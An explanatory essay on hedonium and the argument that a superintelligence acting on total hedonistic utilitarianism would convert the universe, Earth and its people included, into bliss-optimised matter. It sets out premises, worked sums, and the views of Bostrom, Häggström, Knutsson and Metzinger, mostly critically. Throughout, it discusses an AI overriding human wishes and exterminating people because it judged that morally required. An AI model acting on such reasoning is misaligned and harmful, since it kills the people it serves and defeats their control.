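# Hedonium and the fear that a morally correct AI would replace humanity with happier minds

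## Hedonium, total utilitarianism and an AI that acts on moral truth

Hedonium is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. The fear is that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans in practically every field, would spread out from Earth and turn planets, stars and eventually whole galaxies into hardware that only runs blissful experience. It would also take apart the Earth and the people living on it, because their atoms would yield more pleasure if rearranged. The AI would do this because it had worked out what morality requires, not because of sabotage or malice towards humanity.

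The moral theory behind this picture is a form of utilitarianism, which is more than two centuries old and still has able defenders. In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, the philosopher David Pearce (2019) remarks that classical utilitarianism began as an ethic for legislators rather than for biologists or computer scientists. Legislators could reform prisons, but they had no way to replace citizens with happier ones. Pearce thinks that mature technology may bring out a hidden implication of the theory, namely that its adherents seem committed to converting all the matter and energy within reach, including humans and nonhuman animals, into a fairly uniform substance optimised for bliss. On his account, this commitment holds even if the technology is remote, since a utilitarian cannot count a pleasure for less merely because it is a thousand years away.

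### Welfare and how the total view adds it up

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the one who lives it, which is different from how useful or admirable the life is. A spy, for example, may serve her country very well and still be miserable.

In philosophy, hedonism is the theory that welfare consists only of pleasure minus suffering, not a recommendation to live indulgently. Pummer (2017) defines it as the view that pleasure is the only thing non-derivatively good for individuals and pain the only thing non-derivatively bad for them, where "non-derivatively" means apart from anything it leads to. Health and friendship still matter to a hedonist, but only for the pleasure they bring or the suffering they prevent. Most opponents of hedonism agree that pleasure is good in itself for people but deny that it is the only thing that is.

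*A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being (2016)* offers a sharper test. According to hedonism, if two beings felt exactly the same pleasures and pains during their lives, their lives as wholes went equally well, whatever else set them apart. The test is slightly too broad on its own, because it also admits "dolorism", the perverse view that pain is the good and pleasure the bad. A hedonist therefore also needs Pummer's statement of which one is good and which is bad. The test matters for hedonium because it leaves out memory, achievement, body and species. A mind that felt the same pleasures and pains as a human, but had nothing else that makes up a human life, would have fared just as well as the human.

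The total view, or totalism, holds that an outcome is better the larger the sum of welfare in it, whoever has the welfare. If w₁, w₂, … wₙ are the lifetime welfare levels of everyone who exists in an outcome, its value is w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ. A life has zero welfare if its pleasure and suffering cancel out.

If one outcome contains ten people with a welfare of 8 each, its total is 80. If another contains thirty different people with a welfare of 3 each, its total is 90. The total view ranks the second outcome higher, although everyone in it is worse off than everyone in the first and none of the original ten exists. If the second outcome also contains a thirty-first person, who suffers so much that their welfare is −15, its total drops to 75 and the first outcome ranks higher. An outcome with a single being whose welfare is 100 ranks above all of these, even if that being uses up everything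 the original ten would have lived on. On the total view, it doesn't matter who exists, and the number of beings matters only through the welfare each one adds.

Besides ranking outcomes, total hedonistic utilitarianism imposes a duty to bring about the best one available. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this duty a strict form, in which an act is right, or even permissible, only if no other feasible act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (Haggstrom, 2014) quotes and discusses this version. Under that rule the second-best act is wrong, however good its results. The theory's claims are separable, so someone can be a hedonist about welfare and still deny that the bigger sum always makes the better world, or can accept the sums and still deny that anyone has a duty to maximise them.

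### Where the words came from

The vocabulary starts with "computronium", which Norman Margolus and Tommaso Toffoli of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed in 1991 as a programmable material that could model virtually any real object. Writers on AI now mostly use the word to mean matter arranged to be the best possible computer.

"Utilitronium" follows the same pattern, with utility in place of computing power. A user of LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, created an entry for it on 7 June 2010, noting that the word was hard to find by search engine but that commenters on the site had already mentioned the concept (LessWrong, 2010). An early draft included the guess that a classical utilitarian's utilitronium would be computronium that simulates minds in the highest pleasure a mind can experience. For a paperclip maximiser, the stock example of an AI that wants only paperclips,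 it would be paperclips. A rewrite in July added that no uniform arrangement of matter would best serve an agent with more complex values, a qualification that remains in the AI Alignment Forum's *Utilitronium* entry. The same rewrite described a "utilitronium shockwave", the conversion of all matter into utilitronium as fast as possible, in a wave moving outward at close to the speed of light.

LessWrong had a separate entry for "orgasmium", which its editors later renamed "hedonium". The old discussion page, which includes a reply from January 2011, records a disagreement over whether to merge this entry into the one on utilitronium. The editor who objected distinguished the two well. Utilitronium is as useful as possible to whoever made it and need not be sentient, whereas orgasmium itself has the experience.

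The term "hedonium" appeared the following year. The *Hedonium* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, credits it to Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes on the long-run future. In his essay *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (Shulman, March 2012), he defined hedonium as computronium optimised to produce the maximum pleasure per unit of energy, and "dolorium" as its counterpart for pain, in order to ask whether a joule produces as much pleasure as pain. He wanted both terms because he thought animal life generates pleasure and pain at a very low density compared with what technology may one day permit. If a civilisation colonised the galaxy and devoted a nontrivial part of its resources to either substance, the resulting pleasure or pain would outweigh everything that creatures on Earth feel, at least for a hedonistic utilitarian.

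Utilitronium, in its broad sense, is matter arranged to produce as much as possible of whatever a theory counts as valuable. If the theory is hedonism, utilitronium is hedonium. For a preference utilitarian, who values the satisfaction of preferences instead of pleasure, it would be something else. Many writers still use the two words for the same thing, including Pearce, who plainly means hedonium when he writes "utilitronium".

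Definitions of hedonium also differ in a more important way. The current LessWrong entry describes it as a homogeneous substance with limited consciousness, in a constant state of supreme bliss, which builds a guess about the best design into the meaning of the word. Shulman's definition requires only that hedonium produce the most pleasure from a given supply of energy, so a varied society of talkative, curious minds would qualify if it did that. Most writers expect something simpler and duller. They may well be right, but that expectation needs an argument, which the definition does not supply.

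Bostrom distinguishes hardware from experience. In his scenario, the AI may build computronium and then use it to run the computations that give rise to pleasure. He assumes that the right kind of computation is enough for experience, which some philosophers of mind deny.

### A moral truth that a machine could find

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are objectively true, meaning roughly that they would be true whatever anyone thought of them. Many people doubt this. Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, who disagrees with the doubters, writes in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* that they suspect ethics is just the opinion of a person or a culture, and that moral views only express how people would like the world to be and others to behave. If the doubters are right, a superintelligence that had learned everything about what humans prefer would have nothing further to discover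 about ethics, whereas if the realists are right, it would still have moral truths to discover, much as a theorem can be true before anyone has proved it.

Moral truth is better compared to mathematics than to physics. In the comments on *Superintelligence 24* (2015), the researcher Katja Grace's post on this part of Bostrom's book for her online reading group, one participant likened objective morality to a law of nature, such as one that let a yogi levitate only if he led a moral life. Another asked whether torture would be moral in a universe where torturing people let you levitate. Presumably it would not, so a law of nature that rewards an act is not enough to make the act moral. A third participant proposed that moral claims are objective if their truth does not depend on what is in the mind of the person making them. This definition does not explain what, if anything, makes them true.

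Bostrom (2006), in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, reasoned that so far as ethics is a cognitive pursuit, a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking. The argument therefore depends on how much of ethics is cognitive. Another member of Grace's group observed that people test moral theories largely by their gut reactions to what the theories imply, and that those reactions probably come from human evolutionary history. An AI without that history might have nowhere to start, or might reject the reactions as arbitrary. Most people balk at implications like hedonium. An AI that reasoned its way past that reaction might have understood more than humans can, or it might have lacked evidence that humans have.

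In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a design option for a morally superior machine, which he called "moral rightness". Programmers would give the AI the goal of doing whatever is morally right and let it use its superior reasoning to work out which acts those are, instead of writing a moral code for it. The approach is attractive because any code people wrote today would probably contain mistakes, and an AI built to follow it would repeat them indefinitely.

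The main rival proposal is coherent extrapolated volition, from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, under which the AI does what humanity would want it to do if people knew more and had thought for longer. The programmers would have to decide whose wishes count and how much agreement to require, and humanity's improved wishes might still be odious. The moral rightness proposal avoids both problems, but it needs a fallback in case there is no moral truth. Haggstrom, who leans towards thinking there is none, suggests telling the AI to shut itself down in that case or take some other action its makers have judged harmless.

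The proposal does not instruct the AI to look after human beings, so whether they do well under it depends entirely on what morality requires. Grace summed up the position in her notes: if moral realism is true, moral rightness improves on extrapolated volition, though it may be terrible for us. Bostrom considered a softer version in which the AI follows humanity's extrapolated wishes so long as it does nothing impermissible. Under total hedonistic utilitarianism, the AI would have almost no room to follow those wishes, because every act short of the best is impermissible. Dropping moral rightness altogether might not remove the problem either. Grace pointed out that if people care about objective morality, an AI trying to fulfil their considered wishes would look for it too.

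An AI that finds the moral truth might not act on it. Bostrom's proposal is to design the AI so that it does, which assumes that engineers could install such a goal. Many people new to the subject suppose that no such design is necessary, because a sufficiently intelligent being would see what is right and do it. Haggstrom guesses that this is probably false but doesn't rule it out. It would contradict Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any values can go with any degree of intelligence, but Haggstrom observes that nobody has strictly proved that thesis. If we grant for the sake of argument that the AI acts on whatever moral truth it finds, a question in moral philosophy remains: would total hedonistic utilitarianism, if true, really require the AI to replace us?

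### Why this is not a badly specified goal

The more familiar worry about powerful AI is that it will pursue the goal its programmers wrote rather than the one they had in mind. Suppose they tell an AI to make people happy. It might find that electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres achieve this more reliably than any service it could perform, and implant them. Or it might copy people's minds into computers and replay one ecstatic minute endlessly. A superintelligence would probably understand that the programmers never meant this, but that understanding would give it no reason to change its goal. The LessWrong entry on hedonium warns of this kind of failure when it says that an AI programmed to "maximize happiness" might simply tile the universe with hedonium.

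The misprogrammed AI and the morally correct one could leave identical universes. In the first case, the programmers wrote a goal that didn't match what they wanted, and a better-written goal would fix the problem. In the second, the makers asked for whatever is right, and the AI found out what that is. If the theory is true, the AI made no moral mistake in carrying it out. The goal already matched what the makers asked for, so writing it more carefully would change nothing. A critic has to argue that the theory is false or that it does not recommend hedonium. A critic who can do neither is left preferring human survival to what morality demands.

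An AI that aimed at pleasure but had a faulty test for it might fill the galaxies with computations that feel nothing. A hedonist would regret that as much as anyone, so this failure is another case of a badly specified goal. People disagree, however, about real hedonium. According to the same entry, some of those who expect a happiness-maximising AI to produce it consider that a good thing, while others take its undesirability as evidence that what people ultimately value does not all reduce to happiness.

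## The argument that the best outcome contains no humans

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses hedonium to test a design proposal for AI. He supposes, for illustration, that total hedonistic utilitarianism is true and that the AI knows it. The AI might then convert the accessible universe into hedonium. Bostrom writes that we would all likely die, because simulating existing human brains is not the most efficient way to produce pleasure.

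The word "simulating" rules out letting people give up their bodies and live on as software, because a faithful copy of a human brain would still use much of its computation for things other than pleasure. Bostrom (2014) explained in *Science AMA series* that an AI pursuing efficiency might leave out memory, perception, language and any other faculty that pleasure does not require. Bostrom also thinks we would lose more than the rest of an ordinary human life, because a friendly superintelligence could have given us far longer and richer lives.

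Nothing in the passage argues that the theory is true. The scenario depends on six claims, which a critic can attack one at a time:

1. Welfare is pleasure minus suffering.
2. The value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare in it, whoever has it.
3. One ought to bring about the best available outcome, and any lesser act is wrong.
4. Some arrangement of matter yields more welfare per unit of resources than humans do.
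5. The AI could turn the matter and energy that humans use into that arrangement.
6. The AI knows all this, is moved by it and is able to act on it.

If all six are true, the AI will replace humanity with hedonium.

### How the conclusion follows

Suppose the AI can reach R units of resources, of which humans use a small part, r. Let h be the welfare each unit yields while humans use it, and d the welfare it yields as hedonium. If the AI converts everything except what humans use, total welfare is d(R − r) + hr. If it converts everything, the total is dR, which is greater by (d − h)r. Premise 4 amounts to the claim that d is larger than h, so this difference is positive whenever humans use any resources at all. An outcome that contains humans is therefore never the best one available.

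Premises 1, 2, 4 and 5 are enough to conclude that the best outcome contains no humans. Premise 3 adds a duty that makes it wrong to spare humanity, and premise 6 adds a prediction about what the AI will do.

The gap between d and h need not be large. In *The World Destruction Argument*, Knutsson (2017) describes a case, "Suboptimal Earth", in which someone can kill everybody and replace them with genetically modified beings, brains in vats or sentient machines. This would increase the future sum of welfare, possibly only slightly. Traditional utilitarianism, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight, implies that the killing would be right. It implies the same in a companion case where the world has already become a paradise without any suffering, so the argument doesn't depend on human lives going badly.

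Hedonism (premise 1) matters because it places no value on anything that hedonium lacks. If knowledge or friendship also contributed to a good life, hedonium might not be the densest form of welfare. Under the total view (premise 2), only the sum of welfare counts, so it is irrelevant that the whole gain of (d − h)r goes to minds that do not exist yet while existing people bear the whole loss.

Premise 4 must compare hedonium with the most efficient beings that would still count as human, not just with humans as they are now, because the AI could also improve humans. If it could raise a woman's welfare per unit of resources to d while she remained human, the best outcome might include her. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström 2021) describes hedonium as the configuration of matter with the most pleasure per kilogram and second,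 whereas Shulman measured pleasure per unit of energy. An arrangement could do well on one measure and badly on the other, so the argument should use welfare per unit of whichever resource runs out first.

Premise 5 has to account for the resources needed to take the Earth apart. If the energy required would have produced more pleasure elsewhere, the AI would have a reason to leave the planet alone. Humans might still die. Knutsson points out that an AI with roughly utilitarian values might starve us by using up resources for larger goals, or kill us to stop us from interfering. It might also use us as raw material or fuel to colonise space faster or to create beings that produce welfare more effectively.

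### Knowing the moral truth, caring about it and acting on it

Premise 6 combines claims about the AI's knowledge, motivation and power. Häggström's 2021 paper separates knowledge from motivation in reply to Müller and Cannon, who had argued that a superintelligence, being good at ethical reasoning, would see how wrong it is to kill everyone and would change its goals. One of their examples was an AI whose only goal is to win at the board game Go. Häggström replies that such an AI could work out that killing all humans would reduce the world's net pleasure and still kill them if that improved its chances of winning.

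Müller and Cannon's hope therefore requires that there is an objective moral truth, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and that discovering it compels the agent to act accordingly. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and notes that, even if it held, it would save us only if morality favours human survival. If the moral truth is hedonistic utilitarianism, and every superintelligence discovers and obeys it, then building one dooms us, whatever goal its makers gave it.

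Premise 6 could also be true by design if the AI were built according to the moral rightness proposal. Its makers would then have to choose between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe before switching it on.

*Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, focuses more on the danger from AI's makers than from the AI. According to the commentary, many influential people at AI companies lean towards total utilitarianism, and some of them might accept a risk of human extinction to preserve the chance of a universe full of blissful AIs, though perhaps none would endorse extinction itself. It also cites the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates that roughly one in ten people working in AI would accept the end of humanity because they expect AI to be morally better than we are. This is weak evidence that many in the industry accept this particular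 argument, because it is one person's estimate and people can think AI morally superior without being hedonists or total utilitarians.

An agent that accepted premises 1 to 5 might still hold back for fear of failure. Knutsson observes that a botched attempt to replace humanity could prevent vast amounts of happiness, or even create vast amounts of suffering, so a careful and peaceful approach to advanced AI may well be best by utilitarian standards. This gives humans some protection, but only until an agent is confident enough of success, as a superintelligence in secure control of its surroundings presumably would be.

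### Why the size of the universe does not save us

On a linear view, attainable value grows in proportion to the resources used, so each kilogram adds as much as the one before. An AI with a hundred billion galaxies would therefore still have reason to use a planet as small as Earth.

Suppose the reachable universe consists of a million equal blocks of matter. Humans use one block, which yields 1 unit of welfare but would yield 100 as hedonium. If the AI converts everything, the total is 100,000,000. If it spares the humans, the total is 99,999,901, a loss of 99 units, or about a millionth of the attainable welfare. With only ten blocks, the totals would be 1,000 and 901, a loss of about a tenth. But the loss is 99 units in both cases, and the total view ranks outcomes by their sums, so the AI has the same reason to convert the last block as it had to convert the first.

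Haggstrom makes this point against Bostrom's idea of reserving the Milky Way for humans. The rest of the universe becomes hedonium whichever option the AI's makers choose, so what happens there is irrelevant to the choice. He suspects that appealing to the Milky Way's small share of the universe is as misguided as justifying a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive and well.

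In other work, Bostrom counts unused cosmic resources as a loss because an advanced civilisation could have used them to create "value-structures", such as sentient beings living worthwhile lives. By the same reasoning, a planet that yields less welfare than it could is also a loss, though a smaller one. On a bounded view, value approaches a ceiling, so the millionth block adds almost nothing, but accepting this view means giving up the plain sum in premise 2.

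If the universe is infinite and already contains infinitely many happy and unhappy people, then, as Bostrom explains, adding or removing a finite amount of welfare leaves the infinite quantities unchanged. A member of Grace's reading group used this to argue against Haggstrom that no finite act makes a difference if the universe is infinite and morality works by adding things up. Another member asked whether it would then follow that no finite action of any sort matters. It would, and that conclusion is unacceptable, because it implies that the AI would do no harm by either sparing the Earth or destroying it. Bostrom surveyed a variety of ways to avoid this paralysis and found that none works perfectly. If one of them lets the AI rank its acts by the difference they make within the region it can affect, the gain of (d − h)r counts again.

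### Whether only the best act is permissible

Many philosophers reject premise 3. In a 2009 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, which Bostrom cites in *Superintelligence*, 23.6% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results. 25.9% favoured deontology, on which some acts are wrong even if they have the best results. An absolute prohibition on killing the innocent would block the argument. It is less clear whether a utilitarian can block it.

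A common utilitarian reply is that people do more good if they live by firm rules, including a rule against killing, than if they calculate the results of each act. Knutsson finds this unsatisfactory because utilitarianism is a criterion of rightness, and by that criterion the killing would still be right whenever it had the best results, even if people with the best dispositions would never do it. He adds that if people should ever calculate, they should do so when the stakes are enormous. The reply looks even weaker for a superintelligence, since the usual case for rules is that humans often miscalculate or deceive themselves.

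Bostrom tries to soften the requirement by proposing that the AI follow humanity's extrapolated wishes within the limits of what is permissible. He calls this "moral permissibility", and it is the actual target of his hedonium passage. If morality consists of a few basic constraints, many acts are permissible and humanity's wishes can shape the future. Under a maximising theory, however, only the best act and any that exactly tie with it are permissible. Humanity's wishes might then determine which of two equally blissful patterns the hedonium takes, but they could not keep humans alive, because sparing them makes the outcome worse by (d − h)r and breaks the tie.

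Under the proposal, the AI would also shut itself down in certain cases, one of which is that its makers acted impermissibly in creating it. With a maximising theory, this condition is circular, because whether the makers acted permissibly depends on what the AI does. If the AI carries on and fills the universe with hedonium, creating it was probably the best thing its makers could have done, so they acted permissibly and the AI has no reason to stop. If it shuts down, they passed up an immense good that another design would have secured, so they acted impermissibly and the shutdown was correct. Both answers are self-consistent, and the instruction doesn't settle which one the AI should reach.

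Satisficing utilitarianism replaces the duty to do the best with a duty to do well enough. Suppose an act is permissible if it achieves at least 99% of the best attainable total. In the example with a million blocks, sparing humanity reduces the total by only a millionth, so the AI may do it. Bostrom's permissibility proposal would then work as he intended, provided that humanity's considered wish is to survive. But an AI instructed only to act permissibly, and not to follow that wish, could either spare us or convert everything, because both pass the threshold.

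Satisficing has a worse problem, which is that it would also let the AI kill everyone and leave the Earth bare, to nobody's benefit. A threshold of 99% allows a shortfall of a million units, and this would fall short by only 100. A satisficer can add that the AI may fall short of the best only to avoid harming someone, but then the rule about harm protects us, and the threshold only allows the AI to follow it. The level of the threshold is also hard to justify. At 99.99999%, sparing humanity would be wrong again, and I can find nothing in the idea of "good enough" that favours one figure over the other.

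Scalar utilitarianism ranks acts as better or worse but doesn't classify them as right or wrong, so it rejects premise 3 and with it the duty to replace humanity. It still ranks total conversion highest, 99 units above sparing humanity. What the AI does then depends on its instructions. Under the permissibility proposal, it must shut down, as in other cases, because "permissible" would have no well-specified meaning. Under the moral rightness proposal, Bostrom suggests in a note that if the true theory has no threshold for rightness, the AI could perform one of the morally best feasible acts. The AI would then produce hedonium because its designers chose to maximise, not because morality required it. A scalar utilitarian would accept that the designers do nothing wrong by choosing otherwise, but would still judge the result to be worse.

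### If every life has a negative balance

The same theory could lead to an empty universe. Haggstrom imagines that the AI finds that hedonistic utilitarianism is true and that every sentient being suffers more than it enjoys. Total welfare is then negative as long as any of them exist, and the best attainable total is zero, which requires that none exist. The AI would therefore do its best to exterminate them. Premises 1, 2, 3 and 6 are unchanged. The only difference is that d, the welfare from the best possible use of a unit of resources, is now negative, so the best amount of sentient matter is none.

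Haggstrom acknowledges that many people, himself included, report being mostly happy, but he sees no reason why evolution couldn't have given us highly delusional views about our own happiness. This doubt is fair for creatures that evolved but much weaker for minds that an AI would design from scratch, and the scenario requires a negative balance for those minds too. If even one possible arrangement of matter has a positive balance, the AI should clear away the unhappy beings and build that arrangement, which is the hedonium scenario.

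The conclusion that an empty universe is best requires something closer to Knutsson's own view that positive welfare does not exist and never will. He reports that he has never noticed himself having an experience he would call above neutral, and that even at moments of great accomplishment he has mainly felt relief. If he is right about everyone, the total view reduces to minimising suffering. Many people would describe their experiences differently, and Knutsson concedes that the dispute then rests on fundamental judgements.

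A less extreme version of the argument requires only that total well-being over the whole future be negative and that no available option be better than ending it. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought that a classical utilitarian could become a "benevolent world exploder" only by sharing Schopenhauer's belief that sentient beings are mostly more miserable than happy. Knutsson objects that a classical utilitarian could reach this conclusion even if those alive now are not miserable, because the total also includes everyone who would live later.

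It is difficult to judge whether even a familiar kind of life is good or bad overall. Knutsson cites two experts who rated the lifetime welfare of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. For chickens raised for meat, the agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood gave 3 and the animal welfare specialist Sara Shields gave −8.

*Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (Metzinger, 2017) presents a related thought experiment. A superintelligence that humans recognise as a moral authority discovers that biological creatures' lives almost never contain as much positive experience as suffering, and that an "existence bias" prevents them from noticing. It concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth. Unlike Haggstrom's AI, it aims to minimise suffering instead of maximising a sum, and Metzinger does not assume that objective moral facts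 exist. He says anti-natalists generally want people to stop having children and do not call for killing anyone. He offers the scenario as a tool for thinking and attaches no probability to it. He also allows that its empirical premise may be false, or that neurotechnology, perhaps with the superintelligence's help, could make it false by giving human lives more positive experience than suffering.

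## What matter arranged for maximum happiness would be like

Premise 4 is that some arrangement of matter yields more welfare per unit of resources than humans do. It does not specify what that arrangement would be like. Whether it would be the uniform ecstasy that writers usually picture depends on the resources needed to run different minds, and on how much of a mind is needed for anyone to feel anything.

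### How much of a mind pleasure needs

Bostrom describes a hedonistic AI that leaves out every faculty that pleasure does not require. It might simulate only reward circuitry, the part of a brain that makes some experiences rewarding. He also lists computational shortcuts the AI could use. It could simulate minds without the lower-level processes of their neurons, store the results of common computations in a table and look them up, or let many minds share most of the machinery that produces them.

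People seem able to lose any one faculty and still be aware and feel pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, observe that much of the human cortex processes high-resolution visual information, yet people who are totally blind appear to be just as aware as anyone else. People with severe amnesia enjoy their meals, and so do infants, who have no language. But blind people can still remember and speak, and people with amnesia can still see, so pleasure may survive the loss of any one faculty but not the loss of all of them.

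Suppose the AI has reduced a mind to a signal that strengthens whatever the mind did just before. Such a signal makes an animal go back for more food. With only the signal left, there is no animal, food or behavior, so it is hard to say who is pleased. A hedonist could answer that pleasure needs no owner, but would still have to explain why this signal is pleasure when the similar signal used to train a game-playing program presumably isn't.

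The search for efficiency makes a faulty definition of pleasure more dangerous. Bostrom's AI will look for the design that meets its definition with the fewest resources. If the definition is even slightly too broad, that design may well feel nothing.

### The best size for a mind

Even if we knew which faculties to keep, we would still have to decide how large each mind should be. Shulman and Bostrom consider a scale that runs from insect-like or even thermostat-like minds up to a single mind with more computing power than the whole human population. Larger minds need more resources and presumably have more welfare, so the best size depends on whether welfare or resource use grows faster with size.

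Suppose a mind that uses c units of resources has a welfare of cᵃ, where a is a fixed number. With B units, the AI can build B/c such minds, and their total welfare is B × cᵃ⁻¹. If a is less than 1, welfare grows more slowly than resource use, so smaller minds give a higher total. With a = ½, for example, 100 units can make either one mind with a welfare of 10 or a hundred minds with a welfare of 1 each, for a total of 100. If a is greater than 1, larger minds give a higher total. With a = 2, the single mind has a welfare of 10,000, while the hundred small ones still have a total of 100.

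In the first case, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, the world's insects may already have a greater total capacity for welfare than its humans, and huge populations of digital minds that barely qualify as minds would matter more than either. In the second case, the AI should put its resources into a few giant minds. Human-sized minds would be best only if the relationship between welfare and the resources a mind uses happened to have a threshold or a kink near our size. Shulman and Bostrom think this would be a somewhat unlikely coincidence, although it would be less surprising on a theory that, unlike hedonism, defines well-being by reference to human nature.

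Even if the human brain were the ideal size, its structure could be wasteful. The AI could replace the tissue that handles fine visual detail with something that contributes more to pleasure.

### Why mild happiness might be cheaper

In *The potatium shockwave*, the economist Philip Trammell (2019) considers how happy each mind should be if self-replicating robots spread through space to fill it with pleasure. His argument depends on convex costs, which means that each additional unit of happiness takes more resources than the one before. Under that condition, the robots would produce more total welfare by creating a mix of mediocre experiences than by perfecting each planet before moving on. The name "potatium" presumably alludes to the philosopher Derek Parfit's phrase "muzak and potatoes" for lives that are only just worth living.

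A simple formula illustrates the point. Suppose that a mind with welfare w costs 4 + w². The 4 is a fixed cost, which the AI pays for any mind at all, and w² is the cost of making that mind happy. If the AI has 1,040 units of resources, it could choose among these designs:

| Welfare of each mind | Cost of each mind | Welfare per unit of cost | Number of minds | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
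| 1 | 5 | 0.20 | 208 | 208 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.25 | 130 | 260 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.20 | 52 | 208 |
| 10 | 104 | about 0.10 | 10 | 100 |

If a mind with welfare w uses 4 + w² units of resources, welfare per unit of resources is w/(4 + w²), which peaks at w = 2. Below that level, too much goes to the 4 units that every mind needs regardless of how happy it is. Above it, making an existing mind slightly happier takes more resources than producing the same welfare in a new mind. With 1,040 units, an AI could create ten ecstatic minds (w = 10) with a total welfare of 100, or 130 mildly happy ones (w = 2) with a total of 260.

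The ideal level of happiness doesn't fall to almost nothing because each mind needs a fixed amount of resources, however happy it is. If that amount is F instead of 4, the best level of welfare is w = √F, which yields 1/(2√F) per unit of resources. With F = 100, the best mind has a welfare of 10 and yields 0.05 per unit. Minds that need more fixed resources should therefore be happier, because more welfare per mind makes better use of those resources.

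Trammell favours mild happiness when the future is long and there is plenty of unclaimed space, but he qualifies his argument for finite time horizons. Spatial expansion then has diminishing returns, partly because a planet settled just before the end has little time to produce anything, so the robots should generally push each place closer to its maximum. Limited space has the same effect. If the AI in the example has its 1,040 units but can reach only ten sites, each with room for one mind, it can no longer build 130 modestly happy minds. It should instead spend 104 units at each site and create ten ecstatic ones.

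Nobody knows whether the resources needed to produce a pleasure rise faster than its intensity. In an animal, a more intense pleasure might recruit more neurons, but in a program its intensity might depend on a single setting that uses the same resources at any value. If so, the AI should turn that setting up to its maximum, and the result would be the ecstasy people usually imagine. In a 2017 reply to Shulman, Knutsson argues that a hedonistic utilitarian wants the largest sum of pleasure, which may not involve the most intense pleasure. He considers it an open question whether optimised hardware would produce more pleasure by concentrating it in one experience or spreading it across many.

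### Whether suffering is as cheap as pleasure

Technology that produces pleasure efficiently could presumably also produce pain. Shulman used H for the pleasure that hedonium produces per joule and D for the pain that dolorium produces per joule. A hedonistic utilitarian could then estimate the value of a colonised galaxy as H times the energy used for hedonium, minus D times the energy used for dolorium. By default, Shulman expected H to equal D, because pleasure and pain may need much the same connections to memory, reflection and decision-making.

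In human experience, the worst pains seem stronger than the best pleasures. Shulman attributes this to evolution. A deadly injury reduces an animal's reproductive success far more than one sexual act increases it, so natural selection favoured animals that felt the injury more intensely than the sex. A designer of hedonium doesn't need to control an animal's behaviour, so they can set pleasure to its maximum.

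In the comments on Shulman's post, Gwern, a writer on technology, objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, and that stimulating a few nerves causes horrific pain whereas pleasure is hard to induce. If pleasure requires a more orderly state than pain, it should take more resources to create and maintain. Shulman replied that a healthy body is indeed more orderly than a damaged one, but that pain goes with disorder only because pain evolved to signal damage. An artificial mind need not work that way. The reply convincingly explains why pain is so easy to cause in animals, but it doesn't establish that pleasure and pain would take the same resources in a designed mind, since the absence of a known difference is weak evidence of equality.

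Knutsson doubts that the question has a clear meaning. He compares it to asking whether a joule produces more "fearons", units of fear, or "pridons", units of pride, when nobody has defined either unit. One proposal from the academic literature is to define the unit as the smallest difference in pleasure that a subject can notice. Knutsson replies that hardware designed to pass through as many noticeable differences as possible might not strike us as having more pleasure, in the morally relevant sense, than a human who passes through fewer. This is a problem for premise 4 as well as for Shulman, because the claim that hedonium yields more welfare per joule than a human also needs a unit that applies to both. Knutsson also notes that H and D leave out the cost of developing the hardware, which might be lower for pain.

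A more radical doubt is whether pleasure can be as good as pain is bad. Some Epicurean views hold that the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* discusses this position alongside the idea that people are mainly driven to relieve needs and desires. If nothing is better than perfect contentment, the best hedonium would be matter with no desires, and lifeless matter such as rock might be just as good.

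The relation between H, the pleasure a joule can produce, and D, the pain it can produce, determines how much dolorium would spoil a future full of hedonium. If the two are equal, the future is good on balance so long as more energy goes into hedonium than into dolorium, and Shulman thought that even quite weak benevolence could ensure this. If a joule can produce ten times as much pain as pleasure, a civilisation that spends just over 9% of its energy on dolorium and the rest on hedonium produces as much pain as pleasure.

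Someone might also make dolorium deliberately. Another commenter suggested that rivals of powerful groups that want hedonium could extort resources from them by threatening to create vast suffering, so the futures with the most hedonium would also tend to have the most dolorium. Shulman asked in response whether such threats would be more common than promises of extreme pleasure. A single superintelligence without rivals would avoid the threats, but a fault could still turn the minds it runs from pleasure to pain.

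### Armstrong's semantic problem

In *Hedonium's semantic problem*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong (2015) questions the assumption made so far, that a program can be happy when it does nothing except be happy. He starts with the crudest hedonium he can think of, a program that continually raises a counter called "My_happiness" while repeating that it has ultimate happiness. If English speakers swapped the meanings of "happiness" and "suffering", the same program would count as a machine for maximum suffering, although nothing inside it had changed. Armstrong concludes that the program only had a counter labelled as happiness and was never about happiness.

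Philosophers distinguish syntax, the rules by which a system manipulates symbols, from semantics, what those symbols mean. Armstrong thinks that a system's symbols have meaning when they correspond well enough to a real or virtual world that the system deals with. Napoleon's thoughts about a battle meet this standard because he could predict roughly what would happen and find out whether he was right. So do the thoughts of a simulated Napoleon in a simulated battle. If a brain identical to Napoleon's appeared by chance in empty space, its activity could be the same, but its thoughts would lack meaning by this standard because they would correspond to nothing around it.

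Armstrong suggests several ways to check that a program's happiness is genuine. One is to see whether the program makes decent predictions. Another is to see whether the relations among its symbols are so rich that they have only one sensible interpretation. A third is to see whether its states have the features we expect of them. Nostalgia for childhood, for instance, should arise when the program encounters something like its childhood home, ideally without a programmer having coded that connection.

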